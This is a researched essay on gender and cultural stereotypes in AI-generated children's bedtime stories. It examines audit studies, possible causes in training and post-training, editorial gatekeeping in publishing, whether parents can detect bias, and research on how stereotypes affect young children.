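Parents often ask for a story without specifying a job or an animal. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) generated about 148,000 simple stories with two OpenAI models and three versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. For about 29,000 of these, the researchers asked only for a simple story that a child could understand.

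They counted male words, such as "Patrick", and female words, such as "madame", in each story and subtracted the female share from the male share. GPT-4o scored 0.432, so about 72% of its gendered words were male and 28% female. GPT-4o mini and the two larger DeepSeek models scored similarly. The smallest DeepSeek model leaned slightly towards females, at −0.057, but it also wrote the worst stories.

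In other prompts, the researchers asked for a story that included a particular trait. The male share of GPT-4o's gendered words fell to about 61% when the trait was stereotypically female, such as empathy, and rose to about 76% when it was stereotypically male, such as assertiveness. The prompts did not specify who should have the trait, so the model was following the stereotype.

Masoudian and colleagues say that male traits amplify the bias, but their baseline was the same model's stories with no trait given, and they had no stories by people. The 72% male share in GPT-4o's ordinary children's stories is close to the 68% of gendered animals that were male in The Pudding's books. The two studies counted different things, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4o's stories are more male than existing children's books.

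### How all of these results can be true

Chen and colleagues and Masoudian and colleagues both tested GPT-4o mini but found opposite gender skews. In the model's stories about jobs, less than 20% of the characters in the median job were male, while in its simple children's stories, about 73% of the gendered words were male. Since the model was the same, the prompt must matter a great deal. Finkley, Li and Walsh chose talking animals partly because they expected developers to have worked on reducing bias in stories about doctors and flight attendants but not in stories about bears.

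The studies also measured gender differently. Spillner recorded the gender of the main character, as did Chen and colleagues, while Masoudian and colleagues counted gendered words for everyone in the story. A story about a girl who visits her grandfather, meets a king and rescues his son has a female main character, but most of its gendered words could be male.

The lead character's likely gender therefore depends on what the parent requests. A story about a dentist will probably have a woman in the lead, and a story about a bear will probably use "he" or "it" for the bear. A developer who corrects gender bias in stories about dentists can't assume that stories about bears have improved too.

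### The evidence behind "embed and amplify"

Rooein and colleagues write that "numerous studies" have shown that language models "often embed and amplify biases", and cite three. One of the three, *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, analyses fairy tales that people wrote, so it is evidence about bias in human writing but not about whether models amplify that bias.

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) examines reference letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. The researchers gave each model a short biography, then separated the sentences in its letter that the biography supported from those the model had invented. By their definition, a man's letter shows amplification if the invented sentences are significantly more formal, positive or agentic than the letter as a whole, and a woman's letter shows it if they are significantly less so.

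This is a reasonable way to find out what a model adds to the facts it receives. But it compares one part of a model's letter with the whole letter, so it can't show that the model is more biased than a human referee. It also wouldn't work well for a bedtime story, where the model invents nearly every sentence. The remaining paper, by Shin and colleagues (2024), is about how to measure social bias in language models. None of the three papers compares generated children's stories with stories written by people.

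Rooein and colleagues didn't make that comparison either, because they had no stories by parents or authors. Muthukumarana and colleagues are more careful and state that their results don't establish that the models' stories are more stereotyped than human-authored ones. The audits of culture, religion and class also lack human-written stories for comparison, and a British author who knew only that a family was Tajik might write about mountains too.

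The claim that models amplify stereotypes is well supported for female animals, which are much rarer in the models' short stories than in people's. It is plausible for jobs such as nursing and carpentry, if people's ratings are a fair guide to what they would write. It is wrong for doctors and lawyers, at least for the models in these studies, because the models' stories reversed the stereotype. Nobody has compared models' stories with people's on nearly all the other things that worry people about generated bedtime stories, including the heroine's hair and the hero's courage.

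In the missing study, researchers would ask parents to make up a bedtime story for a daughter or a son, and measure the gap between the two sets of stories in the same way as for the models. If parents' stories for sons had 30% more agency words per communion word than their stories for daughters, the models' 16% would be an improvement. The study would need many parents, because the gap in GPT-4.1's stories varied so much between batches that a few hundred stories from parents might not be enough to settle the question.

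## Why training produces stereotyped stories

Comparing prompts that differ by one word shows that the word changes the stories, but not why. Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't separate the effects of the training text, post-training and how the program samples words. Most evidence about the causes comes from other tasks, including pictures and stories for adults, and some common explanations are still conjecture.

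### Associations in the training text

A language model learns which words tend to occur together. Rettberg and Wigers use this to explain the national clichés in the stories they studied. "Fjord" often occurs near "Norway", but in mostly American text it probably also occurs near mentions of the Disney film *Frozen* and near cruise advertisements. In a local newspaper from a town on a fjord, it would more often occur near "ferry", "bridge" and "fishing", so a model trained on that newspaper would describe Norway differently.

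Gender stereotypes can enter the same way. Rettberg and Wigers cite research showing that Wikipedia's profiles of men focus on their careers, while its profiles of women focus more on their families. A model that copied this pattern exactly would describe a more stereotyped world than the real one.

Rettberg and Wigers attribute the clichés to GPT-4o mini's training text. They couldn't check this, since OpenAI keeps the text private, but the explanation is still good because human-written books contain many of the same stereotypes.

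### The cue in the prompt

The word "daughter" in a prompt makes a model more likely to use the words that often accompany it in training text. Traits in a prompt also affect how gendered the story's words are. When Masoudian and colleagues asked for stories containing a particular trait, 19 of the 24 traits mostly shifted the gendered words in the direction that psychological research on stereotypes predicts. Across five models, however, the results matched the predictions only 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

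Muthukumarana and colleagues also tried to find where inside a model the child's gender affects the story. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta with 28 layers. The model's internal state consists of a long list of numbers for each token at each layer, and each list also carries information from earlier tokens. The researchers examined the lists for the last token of the prompt, just before the story begins, at layers 7, 14 and 21.

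In the first test, a program used this list to predict whether the prompt had mentioned a son or a daughter. It was right at least 99.75% of the time, even for countries that weren't in its training data.

They then swapped the lists for 96 combinations of country and narrator, generating stories for a son with the list from the matching prompt for a daughter, and the reverse. Because any change to the list might alter a story just by disrupting the model, they also generated stories after changing the list at random by the same amount. If the list controlled the stereotype, a swap should have made the sons' stories more like the daughters', and a random change should not have.

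The swaps had no such effect. Without interference, the sons' stories had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000. The researchers compared swaps with random changes in 12 ways (three layers, two kinds of words and two directions), and chance could explain every difference. The margins of error suggest that a swap shifted the rate of agency words by at most about half of the gap, and the rate of communion words by at most about a fifth.

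This doesn't explain how the model gets from "female child" to friendlier wording. The swaps probably failed partly because they changed the list for only one token. The word "female" was still in the prompt with its own list intact, so the model could draw on that list throughout the story. The effect may also depend on several layers at once. The child's gender clearly matters somewhere in the model, since the unaltered stories differed as usual. But the experiment shows that being able to read the child's gender from part of a model's internal state doesn't prove that this part produces the stereotype.

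### Drawing the words

A temperature below 1 makes the likeliest words likelier still, which can turn a mild association into a strong one.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that brave foxes in the training text are "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40% of the time, and that the model has learned exactly these proportions. The temperature then changes the proportions in the stories:

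| Temperature | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.29 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

If the language model always chose the most likely word, it would make every brave fox male, even though two-fifths of the brave foxes in its training text were female.

Low temperature is probably not the main cause of stereotypes in the audits. Rooein and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and Muthukumarana and colleagues used 0.85, which barely changes the proportions in the illustration. Temperature also mattered little in *Neutrality Bites*. A strong lean at a temperature of 1 must already be in the model's probabilities.

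Raising the temperature may not remove the bias either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models asked to choose evenly between options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the odds in favor of the most likely option were over a million to one, and a temperature of 2 would still leave them at about 1,100 to one. The prompts weren't requests for stories, but the results show how lopsided a model's choices can become when it should have no preference.

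### What image generators show about amplification

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, learned from a public collection of pictures and captions, so researchers can compare its output directly with its training data. In an early comparison, *Fair Diffusion* (2023) reported that gender bias was stronger in the generated pictures than in the training pictures for firefighters, but weaker for designers.

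Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed that how much a model appears to amplify bias depends on which training pictures the researcher counts. For each of 62 jobs, they measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures, then subtracted the same distance for the training pictures. In one example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. The distances are 25 and 40 points, so the model seems to amplify the bias by 15 points. The average across all the jobs was 12.6 points.

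People often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training pictures but only 30% of the male ones. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions didn't mention it either, only about 10% showed women, so the model repeated the imbalance it had learned from captions that left gender out.

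When Seshadri and colleagues counted only training captions that resembled their prompts and didn't mention gender, the average amplification fell to 4.4 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.7. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing prompts with captions that differed from them, although some remained unexplained.

Later work suggests that studies also disagree because their models differ in depth. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained small image models on handwritten sixes and nines in proportions from 60/40 to 90/10. The shallowest model roughly reproduced the proportions, while deeper ones produced too many of the more common digit. A shallow model with as many parameters as the deepest one behaved like the small shallow one, so depth rather than size seems to be the cause.

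In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found that the same trained model could amplify or reduce a bias depending on the settings used to generate a picture. Between 94.9% and 98.7% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers fitted the male stereotype, depending on how many steps the model took to turn random noise into a picture. They add that some studies use real-world statistics as their baseline instead of the training data.

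Image generators work differently from language models, so these figures don't apply to bedtime stories, but the problem with captions probably does. If writers specify "a female knight" more often than "a male knight", counting every knight in the training text would overstate how many female knights to expect from a model when a parent asks only for a knight.

### Post-training and the loss of variety

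Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who rate replies prefer familiar text, and that training on their ratings makes a model's most likely replies even more likely.

To test the first part, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a base model (one that hasn't been through post-training) gave it a higher probability. The strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 when measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

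If several replies are equally good, ideal training raises each one's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Here β is how strongly the training penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. In the fox illustration, with α at 0.57, 60/40 becomes 80/20 if β is 0.24 (γ is about 3.4) and 94/6 if β is 0.1. These figures are illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from ratings in one dataset, and a developer's own ratings may be on a different scale.

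The study gives good evidence that raters favour familiar replies, and this preference could plausibly lead to stereotypes. If a brave prince is more familiar than a brave princess, raters who like both stories equally might choose the prince's, which would train the model to write more stories like it. But the replies in the study weren't bedtime stories, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure stereotypes.

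#### How much variety models lose

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity in OLMo 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI has published in versions from each stage of training. For each creative-writing prompt, the researchers generated 16 replies and calculated how many were effectively different. The base model averaged 6.9, and two post-trained versions averaged about 2.6.

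The stories also became much better. Another model, used as a judge, preferred the later versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A version that skipped most of post-training kept nearly all its variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. Developers therefore have a strong reason to accept the loss of variety.

A parent might not notice that the meanings converged, because the wording became more varied. Two stories could tell the same plot in quite different words.

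Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which learning from example replies preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the version of OLMo 3 that learned from the replies of two other models lost 62% of its variety while learning from those examples, averaged over 15 tasks. The version with examples from more sources lost 38% at that stage and another 23% during preference tuning. The choice of examples seems to matter as much as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the loss isn't inevitable, and that some models' output is more varied than the text they should imitate.

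#### The lighthouse keeper

When models lose variety, they sometimes favour details that aren't common in their training text. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models, using prompts such as "Write a story". More than half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. The name was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

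The name "Elias" was rare in OLMo 3's original training text too. It was more common in the stories used for post-training, but still far rarer than in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words that dominated the models' output, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from such material and towards the few stories that seem safe, but they didn't test this.

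Post-training may do more than strengthen the most common patterns a model has already learned. A small set of approved examples may shape the model's stories more than millions of books do. If the heroines in those examples are gentle, the model's heroines could be too, whatever the books contain.

### Over-correction

Over-correction happens when a developer suppresses a known stereotype and the model shifts to the opposite skew or to neutral wording. It could explain why women hold most jobs in generated stories and why models often call a talking animal "it".

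Researchers have mostly inferred training's role from the models' output. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that women were overrepresented across occupations in stories by ten models, and called post-training the "likely" cause. *Neutrality Bites* suggests that developers use neutral wording as a safeguard, but labels this as speculation. It also quotes Tarleton Gillespie, who found that models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving a character a gender, and wrote that this was "almost certainly" the result of deliberate interventions.

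The evidence that post-training shapes gender in these stories is stronger for jobs than for animals. A model that had learned only from human writing would be unlikely to make nearly all its doctors women. But people also call animals "it" or repeat their names, so some of the gender-neutral wording could come from the training text. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 come from the same developer and handle animals' gender very differently, which hints at a change in post-training, though their training text may differ too.

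*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to "balance" or "debias" genders, every model but one went too far towards women. The correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and a survey of local people fell from 0.45 to −0.22 after the request to balance. This shows that a simple correction in the prompt can reverse a pattern, but it doesn't show that developers made the same mistake during training.

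The same research found that models leaned towards men when they generated media in local languages, especially in India and Nigeria. A correction for gender bias that works in English may therefore fail in other languages. It may also leave other biases in place. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gap of only about 2% between women and men across occupations, with women ahead, but gaps above 10% for ethnicity.

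The best test would compare a model's characters before and after post-training. OLMo 3 is a good candidate because its earlier versions are public and it used the most neutral wording in *Neutrality Bites*. No published study appears to have made that comparison.

### Whether generated stories become training text

A stereotype in one model's stories could pass to another model, because developers train models on text that other models wrote. According to Karouzos and colleagues, one version of OLMo 3 was trained on replies from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, among other sources. Hamilton and Mimno found that about three-quarters of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training came from material derived from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT.

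Generated books are another possible route into training data. Rettberg and Wigers note that many are for sale on Amazon, and developers who collect text from the internet may pick up some of them. There is no public evidence of how many bedtime stories reach later training data by either route, or whether they make the next model more stereotyped.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises theoretical work in which variety inevitably shrinks if each model learns only from the previous model's output. Research suggests that results are more stable if developers add generated text to the existing human text instead. The paper also cites an argument that marginalised communities and less widely used languages may lose variety first, because the training data contains fewer examples of them. By that reasoning, Tajik children who live in cities would disappear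 from the stories before those who live in the mountains, but no study appears to have tested this on children's stories.

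## What professional editors catch and what parents can see

Several professionals have a chance to catch a stereotype in a published picture book before a child hears it, but with a generated story, usually only the parent does. Rooein and colleagues claim that this leaves families less able to recognise and control bias. Whether they are right depends on how much the professionals catch and how much a parent can notice alone.

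### How a picture book reaches a child

Suppose an author submits a picture book about Amal, a girl in Cairo who loses her kite, and whose brother climbs a pyramid to get it back. In a careful publishing house, and afterwards, these people would look at it:

| Who | What they check | What they might ask about Amal |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Plot, characters and language | Why doesn't Amal get the kite herself? |
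| Specialist reader, or "sensitivity reader" | Whether the portrayal of a group is accurate and fair | Why a pyramid, when most children in Cairo play in ordinary streets? |
| Art director | Whether the pictures suit the text and one another | Why are there camels in the road instead of buses? |
| Reviewer | Whether the finished book is good, and for whom | Is the rescue too familiar to recommend? |
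| Librarian | Whether the book suits local readers and adds to the collection | Do all our books about Egypt have pyramids? |

The editor, specialist reader and art director can get the book changed. Reviewers and librarians see it too late to change it, but they can steer families towards better books. Publishers don't hire a specialist reader for every book, and an editor may share the author's blind spots.

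Some of these checks are very selective. The Cooperative Children's Book Center (CCBC), a library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, received 3,638 books published in 2025. Its librarians recommended 231 in *CCBC Choices 2026* (Freimuth, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026), equal to about 6% of the number received. In Britain, Inclusive Books for Children publishes *The best diverse kids' books* (2026), a monthly list of new titles that expert reviewers have checked for authentic representation. American librarians also have to defend their choices, and Rodick's *Representational Balance in Books* offers them a guide to evaluating books amid growing pressure to censor.

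No published study appears to have measured how many stereotypes editing removes. That would require manuscripts from before and after editing, which publishers rarely release. *Inaugural Reflecting Disability Study Published* (Reece, 2026) offers some evidence of what happens when nobody asks the right questions. It quotes Beth Cox, an editorial consultant who helped to run a study of disabled characters in British children's books from 2024. Cox found "a frustrating number of books" in which a small tweak, or a good question during development, could have transformed the portrayal. Many of the books showed disabled people or their equipment inaccurately. Her comment supports the idea that editorial questions help, but all of those books had already been published.

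### Who appears in published books

Much more is known about who appears in published books than about how editors change them. CCBC (2026) counted 491 books from 2025 about Black people (13.5%), down from 574 (15.8%) a year earlier. The numbers of books about Indigenous, Asian, Latine, Pacific Islander and Arab people also fell. Over the longer term, the share of books about Black people has risen from 2.9% in 2013.

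The library can count only the books publishers send. Campbell (2026), in *Kidlit Diversity in 2025*, points out that a publisher could make its record look better by choosing which titles to submit, though she sees no reason to suspect this in the latest decline. The headline percentages for 2024 and 2025 probably use different definitions. Dickinson, in *CCBC's Diversity Statistics show promising growth in diverse children's books in 2024*, reports that 51% of that year's books had significant content about people of colour or Indigenous people. Staff told Campbell that 33% of the 2025 books had at least one character who was Indigenous or a person of colour. The counts for individual groups fell by only 6% to 16%, which is too little to explain a drop from 51% to 33%.

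British figures depend heavily on what researchers count. The Centre for Literacy in Primary Education (CLPE) surveys books for ages 3 to 11. According to SLA's *Reflecting Realities*, the share with a racially minoritised character fell from 30% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. Reece (2025), in *8th annual CLPE Reflecting Realities survey*, puts it at 24% for 2024. Such large swings may be partly due to the survey's method. Full Fact's *A survey of diversity in children's books is flawed* explains that CLPE asked publishers to select and submit the titles that met its criteria, so a publisher that overlooked some would lower the percentage. CLPE disagrees with Full Fact's conclusions. A researcher writing in The Bookseller took the 2023 fall as real and suggested that publishers had treated diversity as a checkbox.

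A stricter count, of main characters only, gives a much lower figure. The charity Inclusive Books for Children looked at 2,189 British books from 2025 for children under ten. *Inclusive Books for Children releases third Excluded Voices report* (Reece, 2026) shows that just 150 of them (6.9%) had a main character who was disabled, neurodivergent or from a minority ethnic background. South Asian children make up about 12.4% of those aged one to nine, but only 30 books (1.4%) had a South Asian main character. Three books had a main character of Middle Eastern or North African heritage, and two picture books centred on a disabled character.

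These counts measure absence, which is a different failing from a stereotyped portrayal. Any one of the other 2,039 books may have nothing wrong with it. An editor can improve every manuscript that arrives and still publish no books with South Asian heroines that year, and nobody will notice until someone looks at the whole list. Librarians are better placed to notice such gaps. In CCBC's *On Books and Publishing*, the library's staff describe noting "big-picture observations" as they read the year's books.

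Generated stories can easily include characters who are scarce in published books. A parent can generate a story with a South Asian heroine in a minute, whereas British publishers produced 30 books with a South Asian main character in a year. But the model may give her a generic plot and a trait like "heritage".

Some published books reach families without any of these checks. Macquarie University reports that the traditional gatekeeping of children's books is nearly absent on the self-publishing platforms where many AI-generated books appear. Sample books often have spelling mistakes, incoherent plots and pictures that don't match the text. If nobody corrected the spelling, probably nobody checked for stereotypes either. Some book generators let customers remove the watermark that identifies a book as AI-generated, so parents who buy the book may assume that an editor has reviewed it.

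Macquarie lists publishers, librarians, reviewers, educators and parents as the traditional gatekeepers. When a parent generates a bedtime story at home, the parent is the only gatekeeper.

### Why one story hides a pattern

A parent who reads carefully could miss most of the differences audits have found, because they appear only when many stories are compared. In the audit by Muthukumarana and colleagues, a 200-word story would average about 6.4 agency words for a daughter and 7.0 for a son. The count varies from one story to the next by far more than that difference.

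We can estimate how much by assuming that agency words turn up at random at a steady average rate. Their number in a story then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. The standard deviation is about 2.5 words for daughters' stories and 2.6 for sons', more than four times the gap between the two averages. If a parent compared one story of each kind, the son's would have more agency words only about half the time, the daughter's would have more about 39% of the time, and the rest would be ties.

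Averaging over more stories reduces the effect of chance. With *n* stories of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((6.43 + 6.98)/*n*). Researchers often consider chance an unlikely explanation once a difference reaches two standard errors. The true gap of 0.55 words equals two standard errors when *n* = 4 × 13.41/0.55², or about 180. Generating that many would take six months at one story a night for each child.

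Even 180 stories of each kind would give the parent only an even chance of finding a difference that clear, because luck makes the observed gap smaller than the true one about half the time. An 80% chance would take about 350 of each. Some of the narrower categories are easier:

| Words about | Daughter's 200-word story | Son's 200-word story | Stories of each kind for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
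| Agency | 6.4 | 7.0 | about 180 |
| Communion | 9.9 | 9.2 | about 170 |
| Assertiveness | 3.3 | 3.9 | about 75 |
| Sociability | 7.6 | 6.5 | about 50 |

The number of stories needed falls roughly with the square of the gap, so fewer than 50 of each kind would be enough for a model with twice the average gap in agency words. But real stories are probably less regular than the calculation assumes. A story about a brave knight may repeat "brave" six times, and this repetition makes the counts more variable and the pattern harder to find.

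Parents don't count words, and a family with only daughters never sees the stories generated for sons, so it can't notice the gap between them however many stories it reads. A professional editor reading one story couldn't notice it either, because the gap appears only when stories for daughters and sons are compared.

The gap may also be hard to see because it matters little to readers. Agency ratings from Muthukumarana and colleagues' reviewers barely followed the word counts.

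### What a parent can see in one story

Parents can spot other patterns right away. About 76% of Rooein and colleagues' stories for Middle-Eastern families took place in a desert, and a parent in Beirut or Detroit can see from just one of them that it looks nothing like home. At that rate, a family's first three stories have a 44% chance of all being set in deserts, which most parents would notice.

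A parent can also spot a passive heroine without knowing anything about other families' stories. If a girl waits in a tower while a prince deals with the dragon, the parent can ask for a different ending without proving that the model is biased.

Missing characters are harder to notice, even when the imbalance is large. Among the animals with a gender in the picture books The Pudding studied, about 68% were male. At that share, a tally of only about 30 animals would differ from an even split by two standard errors. Melanie Walsh and a collaborator read hundreds of these books while studying the characters' gender. Yet in Seattle's Child's *Why are all the bears boys?*, Walsh recalls that individual stories "didn't feel as male-dominated" as the totals later showed.

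This is one researcher's recollection, but it suggests that the detection calculation overestimates how easily parents would notice a pattern. Walsh had far more books than she needed to find the pattern, and still had to count to see how large it was. Readers have no reason to object to a male bear, and few finish a story about him wondering where the female bears are. The editors who published those books may have missed the pattern for the same reason.

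### How parents judge generated stories

Studies of parents are small, and most concern other kinds of AI. Rooein and colleagues cite *Exploring Parent's Needs for Children-Centered AI to Support Preschoolers' Interactive Storytelling* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as showing an "increasing attitude" of parents towards AI storytelling. Sun, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 parents of children aged three to six and describe them as cautiously positive, but they interviewed each parent only once, so they couldn't show that enthusiasm was growing. The participants mostly used talking pens, smart speakers and robots rather than chatbots.

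The interviews still help us understand the parents who are supposed to check the stories. One mother said that reading for 20 minutes a day often left her exhausted, and she sometimes fell asleep partway through a story. Many parents disliked the tools they had but kept using them, mainly because the tools saved them from finding material themselves. A parent who turns to a chatbot for the same reasons may not want to edit what it writes.

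Parents rarely name stereotypes first when researchers ask what worries them about AI-generated content. *SET-PAiREd* (2025), a study of an educational robot, reports that 11 parents worried about content unsuitable for the child's age, such as violence or sex, and seven about factual mistakes. The comment closest to a concern about stereotypes was one parent's mention of "stuff about body image and certain people being better than other people". Six parents stressed that they should be able to review and verify the content. Others had hardly considered the matter, and one of them hadn't thought about it at all before the study.

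*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) found that assurances of safety weren't enough to win parents' full trust. The ten parents in the study wanted control, mainly through time limits and content filters. They also wanted the AI to stick to the chosen storyline and send them notifications. These are sensible requests, but a filter that blocks violence won't catch stereotypes such as the gentle princess.

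Parents seem more trusting in other settings. Futurism's *Parents Using ChatGPT to Rear Their Children* mentions a 2024 study in which parents trusted ChatGPT over health professionals. That trust may not carry over to stories, because a parent can read a story and judge it but has little way of checking a claim about a fever. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that parents who express suspicion of AI will read its output suspiciously.

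#### What parents change

The best evidence of parents acting as editors comes from South Korea. In *AUTIHERO*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 16 parents of autistic children a tool that writes and illustrates stories about everyday behaviour, such as taking turns. The parent enters the behaviour and one of the child's interests, and the tool uses GPT-4o to produce a story starring the child. The parent can then edit the words or regenerate the pictures. Over two weeks, the parents created 218 stories, an average of nearly 14 each.

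Parents revised the title or text of 58 stories (27%). Five parents changed vocabulary that didn't sound conversational, four changed expressions unusual in children's books, and one regenerated pictures that didn't match the characters. The changes Lee and colleagues describe concern style and consistency, not stereotypes.

Nobody checked whether the stories contained stereotypes, so we cannot conclude that the parents missed any. A story written to teach a particular boy to wait his turn leaves less room for a stereotyped plot than one written from an open request for a bedtime story. Fourteen of the 16 children were boys, so the stories had few heroines who could be misrepresented. Some of the awkward wording may also have arisen because the tool wrote in English and then translated into Korean.

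The parents did notice one pattern across the stories, a similar plot structure. Five asked for more varied plots, and some found the stories monotonous. This repetition is easy to see because every story contains it, so parents might notice a plot that a model overuses long before they could detect a gap in its vocabulary.

The study also shows that a parent's own judgement can introduce a problem. Eighteen stories were about stimming, the repetitive movements that many autistic people make, such as wiggling their fingers. Most of these stories taught the child to control it. Lee and colleagues warn that an overly controlling or punitive approach could distress the child, and suggest that the tool offer parents guidance on sensitive topics. A specialist reader might have questioned the parent's request, but the model carried it out.

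#### Whether adults notice when nobody tells them to look

No published study appears to have tested whether parents notice stereotypes in generated stories without being told to look for them. The audits used trained annotators or reviewers who knew what they were rating, and the interview studies asked parents about their worries without showing them biased stories.

In a simple experiment, researchers could give parents a story to prepare for bedtime, with a spelling mistake, a frightening scene and a heroine who does nothing, and record which of these they changed. Giving professional editors the same task would show how much editorial judgement adds. For now, Rooein and colleagues' suggestion that inattentive parents will miss subtle bias is reasonable, but it is based on how hard the patterns are to see, not on any observation of parents.

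### Whether an editor is the right comparison

Parents made up bedtime stories without editors long before chatbots existed. A father might improvise a story about a princess for his daughter and one about a knight for his son. If he asks a chatbot instead, the family loses no professional safeguard, and he can read the whole story before the child hears it.

The claim about editors therefore applies only when a generated story replaces a published book, and no survey shows how often that happens. The loss also depends on which book the story replaces. Several careful readers have worked on each of the CCBC's 231 recommended titles, and a family that would otherwise have borrowed one loses the benefit of that work. The family loses almost nothing if it would otherwise have bought an unedited book online.

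Defenders of the claim can reply that improvised stories vary more from family to family than generated ones do. One father overuses princesses, another tells every story about tractors, and each affects only his own children. A few models supply stories to many families, possibly millions, although nobody has published a count, so a habit in one model reaches every family that uses it. Hamilton and Mimno found lighthouses in more than half of the stories from four models, a pattern that a group of improvising parents would be unlikely to produce.

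This reply is persuasive, but the contrast isn't absolute, because parents who grew up with the same books share many of the same stereotypes. The models made a larger share of their talking animals male than people did, so on that one measure, generating stories instead of improvising them probably makes the bias worse.

#### What parents know that editors don't

Parents can judge better than any editor whether a story fits their own family, because an editor has never met the child. The autism professionals whom Lee and colleagues interviewed relied on parents for details that no outsider could supply. In one case, a parent explained that a child always touched a particular signboard before crossing the street, so the signboard had to appear in the picture. Parents also know whether the family lives near a desert and what the grandmother is called.

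The advantage disappears when the story is about somebody else. A British parent who asks for a story about a boy in Tajikistan may not know that the mountains in it are a cliché. A specialist reader from Tajikistan would know, and this is the clearest case where the lack of a professional matters. The story may also be one of the few the child ever hears about Tajikistan.

Parents can also stop to talk about a story. Sun and colleagues cite research by Lin and colleagues on families reading with an AI agent, in which parents drove about 63% of the interactions. But most of those parents were redirecting the child's attention or clarifying what the agent had asked. A parent has to notice a stereotype before questioning it. Parents can do the same with a published book, so this gives generated stories no advantage.

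#### Bias that everyone can see

Editors have also let plenty of bias through, as the counts of main characters and the male bears suggest. Nobody should compare generated stories with an ideal library.

Even when editors miss a stereotype in a published book, public criticism can still help because every reader gets the same text. A reviewer who criticises a helpless heroine can warn parents who might buy the book. A charity that counts three books with Middle Eastern or North African main characters can publish the figure and press publishers to do better, though the falls in 2025 show that they may not. A generated story usually has an audience of one family, so if the parent spots a stereotype and changes it, the next family gets no warning.

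Audits partly fill this gap, although they count stories that researchers requested rather than those that children heard. Developers are better placed to examine the stories parents generate, much as Eloundou and colleagues examined real ChatGPT requests, provided they protect families' privacy. No developer seems to have published a count of who appears in its models' bedtime stories, or what those characters do.

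## What stereotyped stories do to children

Drawing on general writing about how young children form their identities, Rooein and colleagues infer that stories affect what children believe or do. Psychologists have tested this more directly with stories, pictures and Disney films, mostly in studies of gender.

### When children learn the categories

Children can first apply the words "boy" and "girl" to themselves and others at about two and a half, according to *Reducing Gender Stereotypes* (2022). They show some gender-typed toy preferences in infancy, but gender-typed play increases once they know which group they belong to. *Pretty as a Princess* (Coyne, Linder and colleagues, 2016) adds that gender stereotypes become more rigid between three and six, which is also a common age for bedtime stories.

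Young children use gender to decide what they like. Seitz, Lenhart and Rübsam (2020), in *The effects of gendered information in stories on preschool children's development*, describe experiments by Martin and colleagues in which children liked an attractive toy less if the researchers labelled it as for the other sex. The children expected others of their own sex to feel the same way. King, Scott and colleagues (2020) also report that children think their peers prefer stereotypical toys, and warn that this belief can limit what children explore.

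Children's ideas about race and gender develop on different timetables. *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) summarises research in which children pay more attention to gender than to race. Some children also see gender as more relevant to who they are. Findings about gender therefore don't automatically apply to ethnicity.

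#### Who is "really, really smart"

A study by Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017) suggests that girls begin to apply a stereotype about intelligence to themselves at about six. The researchers described a "really, really smart" person to American children and asked them to pick that person from photographs of two men and two women. They tested 16 boys and 16 girls at each age from five to seven.

At five, both boys and girls mostly chose someone of their own gender. At six, boys still did so 65% of the time, but girls only 48% of the time. The older girls were also less interested than the boys in a game that the researchers said was only for really smart children. Because 48% is close to an even split, the six-year-old girls had stopped favouring women but hadn't come to believe that men are cleverer.

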